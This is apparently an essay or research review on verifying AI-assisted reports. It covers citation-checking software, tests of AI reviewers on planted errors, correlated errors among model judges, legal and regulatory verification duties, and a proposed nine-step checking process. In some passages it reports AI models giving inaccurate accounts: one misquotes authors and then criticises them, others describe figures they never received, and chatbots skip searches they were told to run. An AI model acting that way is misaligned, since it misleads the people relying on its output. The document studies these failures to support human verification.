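Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent, which is true of GPTZero's catch rate, the measure their statistical test compared, but not of false alarms. GPT-5.2 raised none on the generated set but flagged nearly half of the real references in actual manuscripts, so an office that tried it only on the generated set would not have expected the false alarms. Part of the problem may be that general chatbots didn't reliably search even when instructed to, as Shi and colleagues noticed.

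Their own checker did best by far, though its developers also designed the test. False references were also much more common in the test than they usually are. Zhao and colleagues put the rate on arXiv at about four in 1,000. At the catch and false-alarm rates measured on the actual manuscripts, the checker would flag nearly all of those four and about 51 real references, so only about one flag in 14 would be right. Even so, a person would have to look up about 55 references instead of 1,000.

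A writer checking a draft can resolve a false alarm with a quick search. But when a conference uses the software to reject papers, a flag is an accusation against a named author, so Kim and colleagues recommend treating it only as a reason for a person to look.

CiteTracer detected 97.1% of 957 false references from papers that two conferences had rejected for fabrication. The set contains no genuine references, so it can't be used to measure how often CiteTracer wrongly flags them in actual manuscripts. It also contains only fabrications that the organisers had already found, and one conference had used an automated checker to find them. Fabrications that are hard for all software to detect would be missing from the test.

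Checking references while writing also seems to work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, cite an audit of 1,814 references in papers by an AI research system that includes a reference-checking step. The auditors found no invented references. If the references were independent, a true rate of invented references above about 0.17% is unlikely, but the audit had no version of the system without the checking step for comparison.

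### Finding errors in the text itself

None of these tests checked whether writers described the cited work accurately. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested whether software catches errors of substance. Litvak planted 100 such errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught the most, 71. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42, and Reviewer3, one of the commercial tools, caught 30. Together, all the systems caught 93.

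The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted from one paper the details of preregistration (a public plan filed before a study) and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. Without these, readers can't tell whether the authors left out results that didn't suit them.

The 71% figure depends on how hard the errors were. The models caught Litvak's first set of errors so easily that he replaced them with subtler ones, many made by deleting text. He also used a language model to judge whether each comment matched a planted error, and only spot-checked the results.

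He didn't measure false alarms either. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. The other comments may point to weaknesses in the original papers or may be wrong, and someone would have to read about 50 comments per paper to find out.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports how often a software checker was right when it flagged objective mistakes in published AI papers. Researchers examined the 316 possible mistakes it had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%), about a third of which they considered substantive. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors. Its flags were right far more often than a citation checker's would be on an ordinary bibliography, probably in part because these papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each.

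A false alarm can be a hallucination. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One scientist reported that Gemini 3.0 had misquoted a paper's authors and then criticised them for the misquoted claim. A writer who accepted such a comment without checking could replace a correct sentence with a wrong one.

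The instructions also affect how many errors software finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference submissions and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when also told to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the claims about figures with the images. Like the people in the earlier experiments, the models verified little unless asked to, and even then they missed most errors. Alharbi doesn't report whether the added instruction also produced more false alarms.

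In half the reviews based on text alone, the models described figures they had not received. Both models are older and weaker than GPT-5.5, but Litvak and Alharbi planted different errors, so the gap between 71% and 22% doesn't measure progress.

### Review by a second model

In Litvak's test, rerunning the same model on the same papers found no further errors. A different model might find some. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of Korean code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Each contained five planted errors.

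Two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions matched 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 matched 56.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better checker rather than from using a second model. A single GPT-5.4 review matched as many errors as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

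Even the advantage over two Claude reviews is uncertain. Song's software compared keywords in each review with descriptions written in Korean, but 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in that run were in English, so the software may have missed some of what Claude caught. The mixed pair's 56.7% was also the highest result among the available combinations of runs, and the lowest was 44.7%.

Omissions were again hard to find. Depending on the model, the reviewers found 35% to 58% of the factual errors but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. Reviewer models from other developers also flagged some of Claude's real features and tools as nonexistent, much as a citation checker flags a paper that its database lacks.

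### Why several models can miss the same error

Another approach is to let several models vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 pairs of statements. The models had to label the first statement in each pair as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. This resembles judging whether a source supports a claim, except that the source is a single short statement.

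Kohli measured how often the models erred on the same pairs with a correlation that is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges.

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

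The majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong in about one case in 11. (The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the pairs were ones on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable.)

Models from different developers can still make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged which of two answers was better provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent models. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training run did not eliminate the shared errors.

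Pooling comments works better than voting for finding errors, because only one model has to notice each error. Litvak's systems together found 93 of the 100 errors this way, but they tended to miss the same ones. If the 11 systems and settings in his results had missed errors independently, they would all have missed about one error in 6,500, but they all missed seven in 100. The pool also contains more than 3,600 comments on ten papers. Many are presumably duplicates, but someone has to sort through them to find the 22 errors that GPT-5.5 missed.

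### Whether people check less after software

The closest experiment is the circuit-board test by Cymek and colleagues described earlier, in which students found 66% of the defects that a robot had missed, compared with 84% for students working alone.

Suppose a citation checker had the same effect on people who check reports. If it caught 95% of fabricated references and the person, now less attentive, caught 66% of the rest, fewer than 2% would get through, compared with 16% for a person alone. But the software wouldn't check for unsupported claims. If the person became less attentive to those too, the share of unsupported claims that got through would rise from 16% to 34%.

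These figures come from students looking at circuit boards, and people may stay alert to errors that they know the software doesn't cover. A result such as "80 references verified" makes that harder, because it omits that the software checked only whether the works exist and their details match.

### Which checks software can take over

Software can take over the search for nonexistent references and wrong details, provided that a person looks up whatever it flags or can't resolve. The software needs to query several databases and show what it found. A general chatbot is not a good substitute, because GPT-5.2 rejected many genuine references.

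Software with access to the source data can also check figures against it. Lijo's AI reviewer could do this even when the planted error was a pair of transposed digits or a figure from the wrong quarter or company, but the briefs were simple and the reviewer often skipped the lookups.

Software is useful as an extra check for contradictions, faulty statistics and weak arguments. It finds many errors cheaply (about 30 cents per paper with GPT-5.5), but it misses too many to replace a person, who also has to judge its comments. People should still decide whether a source supports a claim, at least until a model does well with full documents and not just single statements. They also have to look for omissions, because every system in Litvak's test failed at finding them.

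These limits may not last. None of the tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, the models that Gusev and Bernal Neira mostly used in September 2026. They argue that a measured weakness applies only to a particular model on a particular date. They propose that experts check a random sample of what AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change.

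## The verification process the evidence supports

Most rules about AI-assisted work make someone answerable for errors. Fewer specify what that person must check, so organisations have to work out much of the process themselves.

### What current rules require

Lawyers in England and Wales have the clearest duty to verify. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court ruled on two cases in which lawyers had put false material before the court, with AI as the known or suspected cause. It held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation and the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them in court or in advice to a client. The duty also binds lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

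Two errors by one barrister show why a lawyer has to open the source. She cited a nonexistent homelessness case, *El Gendi*, under a reference number that belongs to a real decision about a charity's business rates. Anyone who searched for the number would have found a judgment, and would have had to open it to see that it was the wrong one. She also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide interim accommodation during a review, when under the Act they only "may" do so. The section exists, so a search for nonexistent sources can't catch that error.

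The judgment dates from 6 June 2025. Six days later, the junior barrister in the Romanian extradition case repeated two nonexistent decisions, and in March 2026 Pinsent Masons sent a judge its invented rule. The High Court had also told heads of chambers and managing partners to take "practical and effective measures", but left them to choose the measures.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) is looser, calling for an appropriate degree of independent verification or review, depending on the tool and the task. A lawyer might therefore argue that reading the draft carefully was enough. JD Supra's *ABA Weighs in on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that such opinions are persuasive but don't bind state bars or courts.

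The preprint server arXiv punishes authors who visibly failed to check AI output, but doesn't tell them how to check it. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output, such as a hallucinated reference or a leftover chatbot comment. Research Information reports that he said a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept authors' papers before they could submit them to arXiv after the ban. By July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, was describing a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement, only some of them have to submit peer-reviewed work, and that restriction typically ends after three such papers. According to ETV Bharat (2026), a moderator has to flag the violation, a section chair has to confirm it, and authors can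 appeal.

arXiv's ban requires incontrovertible evidence, so it will rarely apply to unsupported claims. It may also miss many fabricated references. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

arXiv normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible. James Miller, an economist quoted in Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026), objected that an author may not be able to check a citation in a language they don't know or on technical material they don't understand. He is right, but co-authors can divide up the checking and still share the consequences of an error, as long as each reference has a named checker who can read and understand it.

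The EU's AI Act comes closest to defining a check. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, an organisation that publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest must label it, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone who knows the subject, with fact-checking as a minimum. Spell-checking, automated review, cursory approval or just having an editorial policy doesn't count. The exception no longer applies if AI makes any substantive edit after sign-off.

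Human review, as the Commission uses the term, therefore includes some verification. But the Commission doesn't specify how many facts the reviewer has to check, and an organisation can skip the review if it labels the text. The rule covers a newspaper's AI-generated summary of an article and a listed company's investor report on its website. It doesn't cover internal documents or, in the Commission's example, a consultant's advice to a client on regulatory compliance.

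An organisation can show that it meets the conditions by following an approved code of practice or, where relevant, its profession's standards. Organisations that haven't signed the code have to explain their own measures and may receive more requests for information. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). When the European Commission (2026) published the guidelines on 20 July, it said they would apply only after formal adoption. The Commission has since adopted them, according to its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November.

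### A process for a research report

None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many errors its checks find. The process below includes that measurement and steps that address the failures in the case records and experiments.

"Tested" means researchers have measured how well the step works on documents. "Inferred" means experiments on related tasks support the step. "Untested" means the step rests on case records or reasoning alone. Nobody has tested the whole process.

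| Step | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each use of AI | Reviewers don't know which passages came from a model | Untested |
| 2. Have the author open every source | Nobody compares the text with its sources | Inferred |
| 3. Look up every reference with software | Fabricated references and wrong details | Tested |
| 4. Have a second person compare consequential claims with the sources | Unsupported claims that the author missed | Inferred |
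| 5. Repeat the checks after any late AI edit | Errors that enter after the last check | Untested |
| 6. Reserve time for checking | Rushed or skipped checks | Inferred |
| 7. Let staff mark a claim "not verified" without penalty | Hidden doubts | Untested |
| 8. State in the sign-off what people checked | Signatories who assume that somebody else checked | Inferred |
| 9. Measure the catch rate | Checks that look thorough but find little | Tested as a measurement, inferred as a way to improve checking |

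The record of AI use should list what AI did and in which parts of the document, for example "AI drafted section 3 and formatted the references on 4 June". Asking people to record only major uses won't work well. Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers and their clients often disagreed about whether research or data analysis was a major use, but both groups regarded editing and summarising text as minor. Deloitte's late errors came from tasks of that kind, so its staff might never have recorded using AI for them.

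In the second step, the author opens each source, finds the passage that supports the claim and notes the page number beside it. If the article is behind a paywall and the author has read only the abstract, the claim stays "not verified" unless the abstract supports it. The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues on answers with linked sources supports this step, though it did not involve long documents.

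It is better to run the reference software after the author has finished, so that its result can't make the author less careful with the claims. A journal might reasonably use the opposite order to save its reviewers' time. The Decoder reports that the *Lancet* team, for example, recommends automated reference checks before peer review.

Claims can still be wrong when the software finds no problems. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent a paper, because they retrieve real ones and verify the citations with code. The remaining problems were small errors copied from the source index and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

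A claim is consequential if a conclusion, recommendation or decision would change if it were false. The second person should choose these claims, since an author could leave out the ones that seem doubtful or not notice that a conclusion depends on them. It may help if the second person reads the source passage and writes down what it supports before looking at how the report describes it. The EduPanel experts committed to their own scores before seeing the AI's, and they seldom moved towards the planted AI scores. The evidence that an independent second check helps comes mostly from images and medicines, so the value of such a check for claims in documents is an inference.

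The second person also needs to know the subject in order to spot wrong inferences and missing studies. To find omissions, they can list the studies the report should cite before opening its bibliography. If they start with the bibliography, they may only confirm that the studies in it are relevant.

To catch late edits, the office can save the checked version and use ordinary software to compare it with the final one. Somebody then rechecks each changed sentence and runs the reference software again. An even simpler option is to stop using AI after the last check and format citations with a reference manager, which takes the details from stored records instead of generating them.

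Before drafting begins, the project plan should set aside time for checking, based on the number of claims and references, and set a date after which nobody adds new text. If the plan only allows "a day for review", the reviewer may spend it on general reading, which had limited success in the peer-review experiments.

A "not verified" mark on a claim helps only if, before release, someone verifies the claim, removes it, or makes clear to readers that it is unverified.

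The sign-off "I have reviewed this report" could describe almost anything. A more useful one would be: "I compared the 60 claims listed in the appendix with their sources. Software confirmed 133 of the 140 references, and I looked up the other seven. Nobody but the author has checked the background claims in section 2." This shows colleagues what still needs checking, and a false statement would be easier to expose. It also makes the signatory accountable for particular checks, which is closer to the accountability that helped the flight students than a bare signature is.

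To measure the catch rate, someone other than the checkers plants several kinds of error in a copy of the report. That person should never edit the master version, because a planted error could then reach the client. One report gives only a rough result. If checkers find 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 56% to 94%. If they find 80 of 100 over several reports, the interval narrows to about 71% to 87%. The office should also count false alarms.

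Planted errors don't measure how many real errors get through, because that number also depends on how many errors the drafts contained. Someone who took no part in the original checks can estimate it by rechecking a random sample of claims from released reports.

### A worked report

Suppose an analyst has used AI to draft a report with 140 references, each cited for one claim, and 60 of these claims are consequential. No source gives reliable times for such checks, so the minutes below are assumptions that an office should replace with its own figures.

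The draft contains 32 errors:

- 4 fabricated references
- 14 references with wrong details
- 6 unsupported consequential claims
- 8 unsupported background claims

This example assumes that the author catches 90% of the fabricated references and half of all other errors. The software then catches 95% of the remaining fabricated references and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, close to what Shi and colleagues measured for their own checker. The second person catches 60% of the important unsupported claims that the author missed. For simplicity, the example also assumes that every correction works and that the final formatting introduces no new errors.

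| Step | Assumed work | Hours | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author opens every source | 140 × 6 minutes | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Someone looks up what the software flags | 14 × 5 minutes | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Second person compares consequential claims | 60 × 6 minutes | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Author corrects the errors found | 26.4 × 10 minutes | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Someone rechecks after final formatting | 1 hour | 1.0 | 5.6 |
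| Total | | 26.6 | 5.6 |

After nearly 27 hours of work, then, we should still expect between five and six errors. Four are unsupported background claims, which only the author has compared with the sources, and an average of 1.2 are unsupported consequential claims. Each of the original six unsupported consequential claims has a 20% chance of surviving both checks, so the probability that at least one remains is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

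The result depends heavily on whether the second check is independent. If the second person catches only 20% of what the author missed, an average of 2.4 unsupported consequential claims remain, and the probability that at least one gets through rises to about 95%. The software may also miss the same false references as the author, for example because a false title closely resembles a real one. In that case, more than 0.4 false references would remain on average.

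The second person could also check the 80 background claims. This would take another eight hours and catch 2.4 more errors on average, or one for every 200 minutes of checking. Checking the consequential claims takes just as long per error caught, but a false claim behind a recommendation could easily waste more than 200 minutes of other people's time. A misdescribed background study often won't waste that much.

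Checking a sample is a reasonable compromise. If the second person checks 20 of the 80 background claims at random, the sample has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the four remaining errors. Finding one would be a reason to check the rest.

### Whether checking costs more than AI saves

If AI saved the analyst 20 hours of drafting, 27 hours of checking would not necessarily leave the office worse off, because an analyst who writes a report without AI also has to read the sources. That analyst does most of the reading before writing the sentences that depend on it. AI allows the analyst to postpone or skip the reading, so part of the apparent saving is reading that nobody has done yet. A fair comparison counts both the reading and the second check with and without AI, since people who write without AI misdescribe sources too.

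AI will still do worse in this comparison on some tasks. That is a good reason to write those reports without AI, but it doesn't justify releasing AI drafts unchecked.

An office that has to cut costs can compare how long each step takes per error caught. In the example, catching one error takes about 10 minutes when someone looks up what the software check flagged, 48 minutes when the author checks and 200 minutes when a second person checks. The last figure rises to 600 minutes if the second check isn't independent and catches only 20% of the remaining errors. In that case, making the second check more independent would help more than adding a third check.

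The process can also give people less to check. A model can add references with almost no effort from the author, who then needs six minutes to verify each one. Cutting 40 references that add nothing to the argument would save four hours. Links to the exact passages would also save time.

Preventing harm to clients and readers who act on false claims is a better justification for the expense of checking than avoiding refunds. That harm is harder to price, and it mostly falls on people who didn't decide how much to check. The Australian employment department asked Deloitte to repay A$97,587. At an assumed A$200 an hour, the checks in the example cost about A$5,300, so they would have to prevent a repayment of that size in roughly one report in 18 to cover their cost. Very few reports lead to a refund, so avoiding refunds isn't enough to justify the expense.

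### Whether the steps become routine

The nurses described earlier almost never made the required double-checks independently. People under pressure could also go through this process without checking independently, for instance by copying page numbers from the draft without opening the sources.

Asking checkers for evidence of their work, such as the sentence in a source that supports a claim, helps a little. Inventing that sentence takes some effort, and a colleague can look it up. But a model can produce such evidence in seconds, so a completed form is weak proof that anybody checked.

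Catching planted errors is harder to fake, because the checker doesn't know where they are. Planted errors also help an office interpret a checking step that has turned up no real errors for months. If checkers still catch the planted ones, the drafts may have become more accurate. If they miss them, they have probably stopped looking, and the office should change the step or drop it.

Planting errors may also keep checkers alert by making errors less rare, as the visual search experiment suggests. Nobody has shown that this works for documents, and checkers may resent it if they feel their employer is trying to trap them. They should resent it less if the employer tells them that tests take place, gives each person their own results and keeps those results out of performance ratings. The results may also help them, since Cymek found that people monitored a shared system better when they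 expected individual feedback.

### Making doubt safe to admit

Workers who disclose AI use risk a penalty, so a process that depends on their honesty needs more than their willingness to take that risk. Junior staff may have the most to lose. Hwang and colleagues cite research in which people penalised novices more heavily than established professionals for work that seemed AI-generated.

Everyone, including partners and senior editors, should therefore fill in the same record of AI use. When all reports contain this record, its presence doesn't single anyone out. The record should describe the document rather than the person, because a running total of how often each employee relied on AI could lead workers to reject good advice to look independent, as they did in Almog's experiment.

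The policy also has to state which uses are acceptable, because someone who can't tell whether a use is allowed has a reason not to mention it. The client policies that Hwang and colleagues collected often had vague clauses about responsibility and long restrictions, particularly on data protection, but little guidance on suitable uses. Some policies told freelancers only to avoid AI at the final decision stage, although earlier steps can shape the result just as much.

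For doubts about individual claims, the office could label every claim "not verified" until someone enters the page that supports it. Nobody has to admit a doubt, because an unchecked claim already has the right label. An author who can't verify a claim chooses a reason, such as "no access to the article" or "outside my field", which also helps the office find the right person to check it.

The marks should go to the second checker, not to the manager who hands out the next assignment. Questions for a specialist could go through a shared inbox, so that asking is less public. Both ideas fit the finding that employees sought help sooner when they could ask more anonymously.

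People could abuse the arrangement by leaving difficult claims for others to check. A manager should be able to see this fairly soon from the reasons they give, and can then raise it with that person without punishing everyone who admits a doubt.

This process does not protect a firm from a client who thinks less of AI-assisted work. A firm can tell the client what it used AI for and what people checked afterwards, and describing the checks might offset the penalty for disclosing the AI use. But the client may still prefer a competitor that says nothing about AI. Clients could help by asking every bidder for the same statement.

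### When less checking is reasonable

Much AI-assisted writing doesn't need all nine steps. If a team asks a chatbot for 20 possible titles or a meeting outline, a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds and everyone can see it is bad. Notes that only their author will use also need little checking, but if they later go into a report, whoever adds them should treat them as an unchecked draft.

An office can also check less when its own audits show that errors in a particular kind of work are too rare to make checking worthwhile. This evidence applies only to that kind of work and the model used for it. For example, a good record on summaries of the office's own meetings is little evidence that summaries of case law will be accurate.

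When AI has only corrected spelling and grammar in a text that was already checked, comparing the two versions is usually enough. The person comparing them still has to watch for small changes in meaning, such as "may" becoming "must".

More checking makes sense when other people will build on the work. In the *Lancet* audit, review articles, which often inform clinical guidelines, had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers, according to The Decoder. More checking also makes sense when nobody receiving the work is likely to object, as with the unopposed Pinsent Masons application.
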